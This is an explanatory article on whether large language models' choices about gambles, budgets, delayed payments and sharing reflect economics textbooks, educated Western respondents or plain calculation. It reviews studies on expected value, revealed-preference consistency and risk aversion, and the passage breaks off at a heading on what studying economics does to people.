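# Do Language Models' Economic Choices Imitate Economics Textbooks or Educated Western Respondents?

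## What are the two explanations, and what does each predict?

Economists have long asked people what a gamble is worth, how to divide a budget, whether to wait for a larger payment, and how much to share with a stranger. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer the same questions, and their answers often differ from the average person's. Two common explanations attribute this gap to different parts of what a model learned in training.

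In *Artificial Finance*, Erdem and Ashok (2025) asked seven models for the most they would pay to play a lottery with a 60% chance of winning $100 and a 40% chance of winning nothing. The median answer was $60. When they pooled the models with survey respondents from 53 countries, the median of all the entries was $13.70.

According to the cultural-skew explanation, a model imitates educated Western people, who wrote a disproportionate share of its training text or supplied much of the feedback on its answers. Behavioural scientists call such populations WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) and draw most of their research participants from them. According to the textbook explanation, a model imitates economics texts and normative theory, which describes how people should choose.

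At first sight the $60 answer favours the textbook explanation. The human answers come from a survey reported in *Risk Preferences Around the World* (Rieger, Wang and Hens, 2015), which found that respondents in all 53 countries were on average cautious about gambles with gains. These respondents were educated. *Estimating cumulative prospect theory parameters from an international survey* (2017), a later paper by the same researchers on the same data, lists the participating universities, including Princeton and Zurich, and notes that the sample leaned young. A model that imitated educated people would apparently have to imitate different ones. That is awkward for the cultural-skew explanation but not fatal, since the students who fill in a survey are not the people who write about money online. The support for the textbook explanation also depends on what "textbook" means, because economics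 textbooks do not tell anyone to pay $60.

### What the textbook requires

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Here that is 0.6 × $100 + 0.4 × $0 = $60. Someone who values a gamble at its expected value is risk neutral, and someone who values it at less is risk averse. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person considers as good as the gamble.

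According to *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026), maximising expected value is the best long-run policy for a gamble played repeatedly. As a rule for single choices, it runs into the St. Petersburg paradox. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The game's expected value is infinite, yet nobody will pay an unlimited sum to play. The standard solution is to maximise expected utility, which replaces each payoff with its usefulness to the chooser. The chooser then maximises Σ pᵢ·u(xᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of payoff xᵢ and u is the chooser's utility function.

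Suppose that utility grows with the square root of the money. The $100 lottery then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is the utility of a sure $36. If utility grows only with the fourth root, the certainty equivalent falls to about $13, close to the pooled median in the survey comparison. A curve that steep is a doubtful explanation of people's answers. In prospect theory, the best-known rival, part of the caution comes from how people weigh probabilities. But expected utility theory allows such a curve, so a person who would pay $13 for the lottery can follow the theory as closely as one who would pay $60.

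So "textbook" covers at least three separate claims about a chooser:

- consistency: one stable utility function can account for all the choices;
- risk neutrality: the chooser values gambles at their expected value;
- narrow self-interest: the chooser cares only about their own payoff.

Standard theory requires only consistency; risk neutrality and self-interest are special cases. Economists often use utility functions that include other people's money. In one such function, from sharing experiments by Charness and Rabin, a person's utility is w × (the other's payoff) + (1 − w) × (own payoff), where w may differ according to whether the person is ahead or behind. Suppose the person can keep 600 while the other gets 400, or keep 300 while the other gets 700. With a single weight w, the first option is worth 600 − 200w and the second 300 + 400w, so someone with w above one half would keep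 the smaller sum and be both generous and fully consistent.

Empirical work on models does not always distinguish these claims. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does so by measuring rationality as how well budget choices about risk, time, food and sharing fit some utility function, so a generous chooser can score as high as a selfish one. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) sorts each of a model's answers into "rational", "human-like" (irrational, but what most people in the original experiments did) or "other". That scheme works where a question has one rational answer. The $100 lottery has none, so scoring $60 as rational and $13 as human-like would treat risk neutrality as a requirement of rationality.

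Models, too, can meet some tests of consistency without being risk neutral. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) estimated the risk attitudes of twelve models in a portfolio task and found all twelve risk averse, to varying degrees. The $60 answer is therefore not universal among language models. The twelve models were only partly consistent. They rejected options that were plainly worse than another on offer, but their preferences shifted with the prompt, and they violated the rule that adding or removing a third option should not change how the other two rank.

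### Where the two sources could enter

Both explanations concern a model's default choice, meaning what it chooses when the prompt contains no persona and no instruction about whose preferences to follow. A persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a person with stated traits such as age, country or education, can change that choice considerably. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, found that the more capable models in one of their experiments mostly priced gambles at expected value by default, but reproduced typical human errors when told they were "very bad at math". The models could produce both patterns, so the question is why they produce one of them by default.

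Developers train a model in two broad stages. First, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Then, in post-training, developers tune it to follow instructions, adjust it according to human ratings of its answers, and reward it for solving tasks such as mathematics problems.

For the text stage, Horton and colleagues distinguish two paths by which information about the social world reaches a model. The explicit path is the social-science literature, with its theories and recorded findings. The implicit path is everything else people write, such as news, social media and books, where they bargain, complain about prices and explain what they bought. The textbook explanation relies on the explicit path and the cultural-skew explanation mostly on the implicit one.

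The two paths often carry the same content, which makes them hard to tell apart from a model's behavior. Horton and colleagues give the example that people prefer lower prices. Textbooks express this as a derivative, but it is also implicit in the Book of Amos, where merchants cheat buyers by shrinking the measure and enlarging the shekel. A model could have learned it from either. The explicit path also includes many journal articles on experiments in which people depart from normative theory, and a model trained on them could just as well reproduce those departures. The textbook explanation therefore needs the extra claim that models by default follow normative theory rather than the behavior observed in experiments.

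The sharing experiments give mixed support for that extra claim. Horton and colleagues gave four models the choices from Charness and Rabin's study, which was almost certainly in all four models' training data. Without a persona, the models did not choose as the original participants had, so whatever they had learned about those participants' choices did not set their defaults. Llama-3-70B leaned towards selfishness, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek leaned towards the largest total payout, unlike the selfish agent of the textbook caricature.

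Post-training could also push a model toward either textbook answers or those of educated Western respondents. Raters may reward answers that sound sensible to them, but their views need not be Western. Erdem and Ashok point to the many raters whom AI companies recruit in East Africa. A rater in any country may also rate an answer of $60 highly simply because it looks like the correct result of a calculation, and the ratings would then teach the model the textbook answer. It is fairly clear that post-training affects risk attitudes, since *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) fitted utility functions to models before and after post-training and found different risk profiles.

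### A third candidate: calculation

A model could also arrive at $60 by multiplying 0.6 by 100. On the calculation explanation, a model uses general mathematical skill and doesn't imitate any particular group or text on economic choice. Erdem and Ashok told their models that "No calculation is needed", but a model can do such a short multiplication without being instructed to. Studies such as *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which compares models trained to reason step by step with conversational ones, are relevant to this explanation.

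The calculation and textbook-imitation explanations overlap. A model that can do arithmetic can compute the gamble's mean, 0.6 × 100, or just as well the $36 of the square-root chooser, so something else must determine which it computes. The question itself may do so, because it supplies two numbers and little else to do with them but multiply. Or the model may have picked up the habit of pricing a gamble at its mean from thousands of worked exercises, in which case it is using a mathematical skill to compute a quantity that textbooks taught it to choose. The pure calculation explanation requires the question to determine the choice.

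### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out the default choices that each explanation leads one to expect.

| Test | Textbook | Cultural skew | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | Expected value, or at least one steady attitude to risk | Risk aversion, at roughly the prices that educated Western people give | Expected value where the sum is easy, errors where it is hard |
| Consistency | High in every domain | About the level of educated Western people, with their usual mistakes | High for easy sums, lower as they get harder |
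| Variation between answers | Little | About as much as among the people imitated | Little, apart from slips |
| Change of language | No change | A shift, if the skew comes from text in one language | No change |
| Sharing money | Keeping everything, if self-interest counts as textbook; otherwise any steady rule | Some giving, as among Western participants | No prediction unless the question states a goal |

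If a model imitates educated Westerners, its answers should vary from run to run as theirs vary from person to person. It should price the lottery at $10 in one run and $40 in another, rather than give the average price every time. Horton and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on text in which millions of people report random numbers between 0 and 1. Such a model would return numbers from the whole range instead of repeating 0.5. Little variation therefore counts against imitation of a population, and Chen and colleagues found that GPT's estimated preferences varied less than those of their human subjects. This evidence is weaker than it seems, however, because post-training that rewards one favoured answer would narrow the spread wherever the answer came from.

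Changing the language tests for cultural skew only if preferences differ between cultures. Horton and colleagues tend to downplay such differences for much of economics, arguing that demand curves slope downward everywhere, not only in WEIRD societies. That argument is less persuasive for attitudes to risk, patience and generosity. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2016) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries and found that these preferences differ substantially between countries, so a skewed model could get them wrong. A model that gave the same answer in Arabic as in English could still be culturally skewed, because habits learned from English text or from raters may carry over into every language it writes.

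Choices about sharing money separate the explanations in another way. Arithmetic can identify the option with the largest total or the largest payoff for the chooser, but it can't determine the weight w that the chooser should put on a stranger's payoff. If models consistently lean one way without being instructed to, that tendency must come from text, raters or some other part of training.

A match on one row of the table is poor evidence about the source. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave twelve models choices between standard and premium products, with short cues that presented the purchase as a treat or as a practical errand. All twelve chose the premium product more often after the treat cues, as people do. According to the theory they tested, people do this because a treat makes them care less about price and more about quality. Only 26% of the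 testable combinations of model and cue showed both changes, so much of the human-like behaviour came from something other than the human mechanism. A model that prices a gamble like an economics student may likewise do so through a different mechanism.

### Why the source matters

People increasingly ask these models financial questions, and a model that treats $60 as a fair price for the lottery will poorly advise someone who would pay $14. How a developer should fix this depends on why the model favors $60. If the cause is a cultural skew, the natural remedy is to add more text by people outside the West and use raters from more countries. That might not change a habit learned from textbooks. An economics course in Dar es Salaam teaches the same expected-value formula as one in Boston, so text from more places may just add more copies of the same exercises.

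If a model's choices come from a habit of following textbooks or of calculating, changing them takes a more direct approach. The developer can train the model on the choices of the people it will serve, or the user can state whose attitude to risk it should adopt. Buchanan and Foster showed that fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen examples, can give a model a target risk attitude. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* also found post-training effective for this. With either method, someone still has to pick the target, and a developer needs to know how different people choose to do that.

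## How consistent are models' choices, and what does consistency prove?

Standard economic theory requires only that choices be consistent, so consistency is where the textbook explanation is most likely to hold. Economists usually test it by asking someone to divide a fixed sum between two goods, then divide it again after the prices change.

### From a contradiction to a score

Suppose a shopper has $100 to spend on each of two days. On the first day, good A costs $1 a unit and good B costs $2, and she buys 20 units of A and 40 of B. On the second day, the prices are swapped, and she buys 40 units of A and 20 of B. She spends the full $100 each day, and neither purchase looks odd by itself.

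If she likes having more of both goods, no utility function can explain her two choices, because they imply that she prefers each bundle to the other. On the first day, 40 of A and 20 of B would have cost 40 × $1 + 20 × $2 = $80. Her $100 could have bought more of both goods, such as 50 of A and 25 of B. She took (20, 40) instead, so she must prefer it to (40, 20). On the second day, (20, 40) would have cost only $80 and she took (40, 20), so by the same reasoning she must also prefer (40, 20) to (20, 40).

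Economists say that a purchase reveals a preference for the chosen bundle over every other bundle the buyer could have afforded. If purchases reveal a preference for x over y and for y over z, they indirectly reveal a preference for x over z. Choices satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) if, whenever they reveal a preference for x over y, directly or indirectly, the buyer never bought y when x would have cost less. The shopper violates GARP with two purchases.

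In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave utility function that rises with both goods explains every choice. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that once a model's choices satisfy GARP, no further test of those choices can show the model to be irrational in this sense. Testing for GARP also requires no answer key, because it compares a model's choices only with one another.

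A pass-or-fail test is crude because one small slip in 25 choices counts as a failure. The consistency score, Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), measures how serious the failures are. The researcher multiplies every budget by the same fraction e before comparing bundles, and looks for the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. With e = 0.9, the shopper's $100 budget counts as $90, and the contradiction remains because the bundle she turned down costs only $80. With e = 0.8, that bundle would use up the whole reduced budget, so she may have been indifferent, and her score is 0.80. A score of 0.95 means that some utility function ranks every chosen bundle above any bundle more than 5% cheaper.

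The score can be 1 even though GARP fails if a bundle that the chooser turned down costs exactly as much as the one she bought. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero when the experimenter draws the prices at random from a continuous range.

In practice, even random choices score well above 0 on this scale. *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences* simulated 25,000 choosers who picked at random on every budget in a sharing task, and their average score was 0.60. Random choosers score even higher when there are only a few budgets, because they have fewer chances to contradict themselves, so any study using the score has to show that its budgets could have detected random choice.

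### What GPT-3.5 and later models scored

Chen and colleagues gave this test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT. They told it to act as a human decision maker and to choose the solutions it liked most. In each task, it divided 100 points between two goods at randomly drawn prices. In the risk tasks, the goods were two assets, each with an even chance of being the one that paid. In the time tasks, they were a payment today and a payment a month later. The sharing tasks used money for the chooser and money for a stranger, and the food tasks used meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran 25 tasks of each kind 100 times, which gave 10,000 decisions. They also split a representative sample of 347 Americans between the standard version and two reworded ones. The table gives the average scores.

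| Domain | People, standard wording | GPT-3.5, standard wording | GPT-3.5, prices reversed | GPT-3.5, list of 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

Under the standard wording, GPT-3.5 chose more consistently than the human sample in every domain. Between 81 (sharing) and 95 (risk) of its 100 runs contained no GARP violations. Luck can't explain this, because 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP on the same budgets. The model also responded to prices more reliably than people did. The correlation between a good's relative price and the relative amount bought was −0.95 or stronger in every domain, compared with −0.67 to −0.83 for the human sample.

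Under the cultural-skew explanation, scores should be at about the human level, so these look too high. The explanation could still hold if the model imitates people's usual choices without their occasional mistakes. Chen and colleagues ran the main test at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely answer, and the most likely answers of a population that makes occasional mistakes would contain few of them. But when they raised the temperature to 1, which allows less likely answers, the valid responses were about as consistent as before, though about 10% of all responses became unusable.

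Giving the model a persona did not change its consistency scores or its estimated preferences either. The researchers told it to answer as a young child or an elderly person, as someone with an elementary school or a college education, as a man or a woman, and as an Asian or an African American decision maker. Consistency among real people varies with traits like these, so a model whose consistency came from imitating people should have chosen less consistently as a child than as a college graduate. But this early model may have just ignored the persona when the task was numerical.

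Rewording the task reduced consistency far more. The standard version wrote prices as "1 point = X units". The reversed version wrote them as "Y points = 1 unit", which left every budget unchanged. The average score for sharing fell to 0.698, with 88% of runs below 0.9, and the model tended to buy slightly more of whichever payoff had become more expensive. Making the model choose from a list of 11 points on the budget line, instead of letting it name any division, also lowered the scores. People also became less consistent under both changes, but Chen and colleagues report that people's scores dropped much less than the model's.

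None of the three explanations accounts well for this drop. A model that followed normative theory would choose the same way under both wordings, because the options are identical. If the model imitated people, its score should have fallen about as much as theirs did. The calculation explanation does somewhat better, because the reversed wording requires dividing by the price instead of multiplying, and an early model could easily get that wrong. However, the score for sharing money with a stranger fell much further than the score for food, even though the division is no harder.

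Chen and colleagues guess that because phrases such as "50-50 split" are common in text about dividing things, a model may fall back on the midpoint when the wording is unfamiliar. "All or nothing" may likewise draw it to the first or last item in a list. This explanation is incomplete, because a chooser who always split the points in half would score a perfect 1, as would one who always took the first option. These habits lower the score only if the model follows them on some budgets but not others.

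Newer and larger models have partly overcome the problem. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reran the risk and sharing tasks on four models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 0.994 and 1.000. Of the two small models, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.980 for risk and 0.994 for sharing, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.953 and 0.968. Llama's risk score was below that of the human sample from 2023. A list of options, now with 21 entries, no longer affected the two large models but lowered the small models' scores, in Llama's case to 0.853 for risk. Putting all 25 tasks in a single prompt also lowered the small models' scores, and Qwen's fell to 0.739 for risk. Wang and colleagues do not report results for reversed prices, the change that had lowered GPT-3.5's sharing score the most.

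The standard procedure may also have made it easier for the model to be consistent. The model answered one task at a time, with the earlier tasks and its replies still in its context, so it could keep applying whatever rule it had used in the first round. People also remember their earlier choices, but they seldom remember all 24 exactly.

The newer evidence on personas is less uniform. Wang and colleagues tried 14 personas, including occupations, and none changed any model's consistency. But the same personas changed the models' choices in 36% of comparisons in a set of games about sharing, cooperation and risk. So a persona can change a model's apparent preferences without making them less consistent. Andrews, however, cites a 2025 study by Wen in which expert roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made models considerably less consistent. Such disagreements are common in the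 field. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the results of these tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

### Why a perfect score leaves the source open

Even a reliable score of 1 would show only that some utility function fits the choices. As Andrews notes, many different functions can fit the same choices, and they can describe very different people. In one example of the risk task, an investor has $100 to invest. A unit of asset A costs $1, a unit of asset B costs $2, and a coin toss decides which asset pays $1 per unit. The table shows four rules that an investor might follow at every set of prices.

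| Rule | Payout if A wins, if B wins | Average payout | What the rule maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put everything in the cheaper asset | $100, $0 | $50 | The sum of the two payouts |
| Divide the money in proportion to the units a dollar buys | $67, $17 | $42 | The sum of their square roots |
| Spend half the money on each | $50, $25 | $37.50 | The sum of their logarithms |
| Buy equally many units of each | $33, $33 | $33 | The smaller payout |

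All four investors score 1 because each maximises a single function throughout. The first is risk neutral, while the last gives up a third of the average payout to avoid all risk. A model could have taken the first rule from a textbook and the last from the common advice not to put all one's eggs in one basket, and it would get the same consistency score with either rule.

The second rule is in the table because GPT-3.5's choices came close to it. Chen and colleagues fitted utility functions to those choices, each with a weight on one of the two amounts and an exponent that sets the curvature. In all four domains the weight was between 0.50 and 0.51 and the exponent between 0.47 and 0.52. With both at one half, the function is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts. Maximising that sum means dividing the points in the same ratio as the units each point buys. If a point buys one unit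 of A or three of B, 25 points go to A and 75 to B.

These estimates fit the broad textbook caricature poorly. Of the three textbook claims, GPT-3.5 met consistency but not risk neutrality or self-interest. Its square-root curve is risk averse, as in the lottery example, and in the sharing task it put a weight of 0.512 on its own money, compared with 0.735 for the human sample.

One curve also fits the model's choices about risk, patience, strangers and tomatoes. People's weights ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 across these domains and their exponents from 0.33 to 0.98, while the model's were nearly the same in all four. This suggests that the model applied one numerical rule whatever the goods were. That is an inference from averages, and nobody has shown that GPT-3.5 represented the rule in this form. But it would explain why personas changed nothing, and it would mean that the score of 0.998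 for risk contains little information about attitudes to risk.

Consistency requires neither reasoning nor knowledge of economics. According to *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, worms choose between foods as if maximising utility, and passing GARP neither requires nor proves that the chooser reasons. In people, too, the score depends partly on the setting. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a portfolio task to 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China and compared the results with two years of their meat and vegetable purchases. Customers who were consistent in the experiment were no more consistent than others in the shop. The researchers also found that simple rules of thumb partly shaped consistency in the experiment. A model's near-perfect score on two goods and 25 budgets is therefore weak evidence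 of how it would manage a household's money.

### Risk-averse and orderly, but sensitive to position

If the score can't identify a model's preferences, researchers have to estimate them separately. Buchanan and Foster did this in July 2026 for seven models with public weights and five proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a raw score to every item in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns these raw scores into probabilities. When the only proper answers are "A" and "B", the gap between their raw scores measures how strongly the model leans towards one. Economists have long used the same formula to describe human choice, but they must infer people's scores from behaviour. Buchanan and Foster read the raw scores directly from the models with public weights. They put the questions to the proprietary models repeatedly and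 estimated preferences from how often each answer came up.

Each question offered two investments, with an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ (the usual measure of how widely returns vary) for each. The model had to reply with a single letter, so it had no room to work anything out in writing. Buchanan and Foster then fitted the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where β is zero for a risk-neutral investor and positive for a risk-averse one. To cancel any fondness for the letter A, they asked each question twice with the labels swapped.

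The risk aversion that all twelve models shared ranged from a β of about 0.003 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.011 for Ministral 3 (8B). This difference is large enough to change which investment a model chooses. Suppose one investment has a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and a safer one has 5% and 15%. For Qwen, the first is worth 10 − 0.0031 × 1,000 = 6.9 and the second 4.2, so it chooses the riskier one. For Ministral, the values are −1.4 and 2.2, so it chooses the safer one. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also found risk aversion in all the models it tested, which accepted or declined contracts that paid off if they succeeded at a task. Their decisions were roughly rational given their own stated odds of success.

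This risk aversion does not distinguish the cultural-skew explanation from the textbook one, because both predict it. Educated people are risk averse, and finance textbooks teach that an investor should demand a higher return for bearing more risk. The question also lists expected returns and standard deviations, which are terms from portfolio theory, so its wording may itself prompt a textbook answer.

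The tests of orderliness are more informative. When one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve models favoured it every time. Their rankings of three investments were almost never circular. Eleven models scored 0.957 or more out of 1 on this test, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. But features that have nothing to do with the investments, such as their labels, biased the models' choices. If two investments are identical, a model with no bias would choose A and B equally often and score 1. GPT-4o scored 0.009, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.000 to three decimals, so it gave nearly all its probability to one of the letters. The best model on this test, Llama 3.1 (8B), scored 0.836.

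Buchanan and Foster also added a third investment that was plainly worse than both of the others. Under the independence of irrelevant alternatives, this should leave the odds between the first two unchanged. No model fully met this condition, and scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 (8B) down to 0.122 for Gemma 4. In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 would mean that the third investment had changed the odds about fifteenfold. The condition is demanding, because a model can violate it and still rank the first two investments in the same order. Mostly, the order held and only the strength of the preference changed, so the third investment could change the actual choice only where the model was already close to indifferent.

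Textbook imitation predicts the first half of this mixture, the preference for better investments and the absence of circles, but doesn't explain the second. Cultural skew allows for mistakes, but these aren't obviously the ones people are known for. In the classic human decoy effect, adding an option that is worse than one of the original two, but not the other, makes the option that beats it more attractive. Buchanan and Foster's third investment was worse than both, so that effect gives no reason to expect a shift in either direction. They didn't test people on the same menus, so we don't know how often an educated investor would make the same errors.

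A more modest account fits better, in which models produce orderly rankings because they have learned that return is good and risk is bad. They could have learned this from either a finance course or many conversations about pensions. When the investments are nearly equal, models fall back on a habit of answering with a particular letter, which probably comes from neither economists nor Westerners. The models that most favoured one position also tended to be the ones most affected by the useless option, as one would expect if both failures had the same cause.

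Fine-tuning changed a model's attitude to risk while keeping its choices consistent. Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 (8B), one towards a β of 0.0001, which is almost risk neutral, and the other towards 0.0045. On menus not used in training, the estimates were 0.00009 and 0.0046. Both copies still always favoured the better investment and rarely ranked investments in circles, and both now treated identical investments almost evenly, with scores of about 0.99. The two models therefore performed nearly the same on these tests even though their β estimates differed by a factor of about fifty, a difference that came from the targets the researchers had chosen.

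## Do models value gambles at their expected value?

Erdem and Ashok took 14 questions from INTRA (the International Test on Risk Attitudes), the 53-country student survey. Eight ask what the respondent would pay for a gamble, which is the most direct way to learn their attitude to it. Two ask what prize would make a risky coin toss acceptable, three are about delayed payments, and one is about a draw from an urn.

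Each model answered the questions in 100 separate sessions, and Erdem and Ashok recorded its median answer to each. The instructions stated that there was no right or wrong answer, that the researchers wanted the model's own preference, and that no calculation was needed.

The table gives the results for the eight pricing questions. In the first six, the answer is the most the respondent would pay to play, and in the last two it is the most they would pay to avoid playing. Erdem and Ashok's published averages include the models along with the countries, so the last column gives the averages recalculated without the models.

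| Gamble | Expected value | Median of the seven models | Average of the country medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of $100, otherwise $10 | $91 | $91 | $29 |
| 60% chance of $100 | $60 | $60 | $15 |
| 90% chance of $100 | $90 | $90 | $30 |
| 60% chance of $10,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $178 |
| 10% chance of $100 | $10 | $10 | $3 |
| 60% chance of $400 | $240 | $240 | $30 |
| 60% chance of losing $80 | $48 | $48 | $25 |
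| 60% chance of losing $100 | $60 | $60 | $32 |

The median answer matched the expected value to the dollar on every question. All seven models gave the expected value on four of the questions, and one model missed it on each of the other four. The wrong answers were $10 for the first gamble in the table, $59 for the second, $5,750 for the chance of $10,000 and $160 for the chance of $400. The $10 and $160 answers may be arithmetic slips, because each equals the larger prize multiplied by the first probability listed in the question (10% of $100 and 40% of $400). But $10 is also the least that the first gamble can pay, so a very cautious chooser might offer that amount.

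A median doesn't show how much a model's answers varied. A model that answered $60 in 51 runs and $20 in the other 49 would have a median of $60. Erdem and Ashok suggest that the lack of variance on some questions may mean that models answer deterministically. But their figures compare the medians of different models, not the spread between runs, so they can't show whether a model's answers vary as they would if it were imitating a population.

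People's prices were far lower, and they rose much more slowly than the stakes. Averaged across countries, the median price was a quarter of the expected value for a 60% chance of $100, but only 3% for the same chance of $10,000. In one country, the median price for the $10,000 gamble was about $10.50. Fear of risk alone can't easily explain this. Some students probably gave the amount they could afford to pay, and others may have misread the question.

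Answers about the gamble that pays either $100 or $10 give direct evidence that some people misread the question. *Estimating cumulative prospect theory parameters from an international survey* reports that about 20% of these answers violated dominance, meaning that they priced the gamble below its guaranteed $10 or above its top prize of $100. The figure averaged under 2% for the other gambles. The average price across countries was even slightly lower than for the gamble that pays $100 or nothing, although that gamble is worse. The human figures therefore overstate caution somewhat, and part of the gap between models and people exists because people answered less carefully.

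Models showed the same attitude to risk in both gambles with losses, but people did not. *Risk Preferences Around the World* found that people in all 53 countries were on average risk seeking when they faced losses. In the table, people likewise would pay only about half of the expected loss to escape the gamble, whereas a risk-averse person would pay more than the expected loss. The models paid exactly the expected loss, so they showed neither the risk seeking that is usual among people nor the risk aversion that textbooks attribute to people who buy insurance.

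One coin-toss question asks for the smallest prize that would make up for an equal chance of losing $25. Five models answered $25, one answered $24 and one answered $50. The country medians averaged about $51, because people usually want a possible gain to be roughly twice the possible loss. The other coin-toss question is unusable because of a wording mistake. The printed version gives the respondent a 50% chance of losing $100 and a 50% chance of losing $Y, where the second "lose" should be "win". The sample prompt contains the same mistake, so the models may well have received it, and their medians, which ranged from $100 to $250, can't be interpreted.

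### Questions without a ready-made sum

The gambles above all state their probabilities, so multiplying is the obvious approach, but the urn question leaves one probability unstated. An urn holds 100 balls, of which 30 are red and 70 are yellow or blue in an unknown proportion. The respondent can bet on red or yellow to win $100. Someone with no reason to expect more balls of one unknown color than the other would put the chance of yellow at 35%, making the expected value $35 for yellow and $30 for red. Most people still prefer red because they know the odds, a tendency called ambiguity aversion.

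All seven models gave the same answer as most of the countries, which was apparently red, though the published table codes the two options as 0 and 1 without a key. If it was red, the models stopped following expected value when they had to supply a probability themselves. This is only one question, but the result fits the calculation explanation better than a general commitment to expected value. It also fits imitation of people, or of the many textbooks that use this puzzle to teach ambiguity aversion.

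The questions about delayed payments also ask respondents to fill in a number, the sum in one year or in ten years that would be as good as $100 now. The models' median answers were $105 for one year and $259 for ten, while the pooled medians for countries and models together were $200 and $1,000. At 10% compound interest, $100 grows to $259 in ten years. At 12% it grows to about $310, the highest median from any model. Some models seem to have picked an interest rate and compounded it.

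Pure calculation doesn't easily explain this, because the answer depends on an interest rate and the question doesn't give one. Something in training must have suggested that 10% is a sensible rate. Finance exercises often use that rate, but so do newspaper articles about retirement savings.

Erdem and Ashok read the answers about delay differently, as evidence of poor reasoning. They fitted a standard formula in which money t years away is worth β·δᵗ times as much as money today, where β captures any extra preference for immediate money and δ is the yearly discount factor. They report that δ was above 1 for four models, which would mean those models valued money more the longer they had to wait for it.

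The paper's medians contradict a δ above 1. The formula gives δ = (X/Y)^(1/9), which is above 1 only if X, the amount required after one year, is larger than Y, the amount required after ten. No model's median X was above $110 and no model's median Y was below $150, so the medians imply a δ of at most 0.97. β and δ may be swapped in the paper, since an X of $105 and a Y of $259 give a β of about 1.05. A β slightly above 1 is unusual in people, but applying an annual interest rate of 5% over one year and 10% over ten is enough to produce it.

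### Is expected value the textbook answer?

The earlier example explained a price of about $13 for a 60% chance of $100 by applying a fourth-root utility function to the prize alone. Textbooks usually apply utility to a person's total wealth, which gives very different values for small gambles.

A common textbook assumption is that utility is the logarithm of wealth. Under that assumption, someone with $50,000 would pay at most about $59.98 for the gamble, two cents less than its expected value. Expected utility theory allows so little caution at this scale because winning or losing $100 hardly changes what another dollar is worth to them.

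In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), the economist Matthew Rabin proved that this does not depend on utility being logarithmic. Suppose that a person, however rich or poor, would refuse a coin toss that wins $110 or loses $100, which seems like ordinary caution. If she maximises the expected utility of her wealth, she must also refuse a coin toss that loses $1,000 or wins any sum, even a billion dollars.

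The proof uses the fact that a risk-averse person values each extra dollar less than the one before. If she refuses the small bet at wealth w, winning $110 would add no more utility than losing $100 would take away. Each of the 110 dollars is worth at least as much to her as a dollar at wealth w + 110, and each of the 100 dollars is worth at most as much as a dollar at wealth w − 100. So a dollar at wealth w + 110 is worth at most 100/110, or about 91%, of a dollar at wealth w − 100.

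Those two wealth levels are $210 apart. Since she refuses the bet at every level of wealth, the value of an extra dollar must fall by at least 9% with each additional $210. By the time she is $21,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was. Winning a billion dollars therefore adds hardly more utility than winning a few thousand, and that is too little to make up for the risk of losing $1,000.

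Almost nobody would refuse that bet, so anyone who maximises the expected utility of wealth must be close to risk neutral over small sums. This strengthens the textbook explanation, because a price of $60 for the $100 gamble is nearly what the standard theory prescribes for anyone with ordinary savings, while the students who offered $15 departed from the theory.

The argument does not extend to large stakes. For the 60% chance of $10,000, the person with $50,000 and logarithmic utility would pay about $5,750. With only $10,000, that person would pay about $4,700. Both prices are rational by the standards of economics textbooks. Six of the seven models answered $6,000. The seventh answered $5,750, which matches the first price, but one answer is not evidence that the model calculated it that way.

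The models' prices agree with expected utility theory at small stakes, where the theory requires near risk neutrality. Most models also stay exactly risk-neutral on the larger gamble, where the theory allows caution. A model has no savings, and the prompt mentions none, but a chooser who had learned the theory, and not only the formula for a mean, might still be expected to price the larger gamble below its expected value. A 60% chance of $10 million would test this better, since hardly anyone could defend paying $6 million for it.

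### What studying economics does to people

A $60 valuation would be weaker evidence that a model imitates textbooks if people who study economics also priced gambles at expected value, because the model could be imitating economics graduates instead. The INTRA survey offers a rough check, because its respondents were students and *Estimating cumulative prospect theory parameters from an international survey* lists where they studied.

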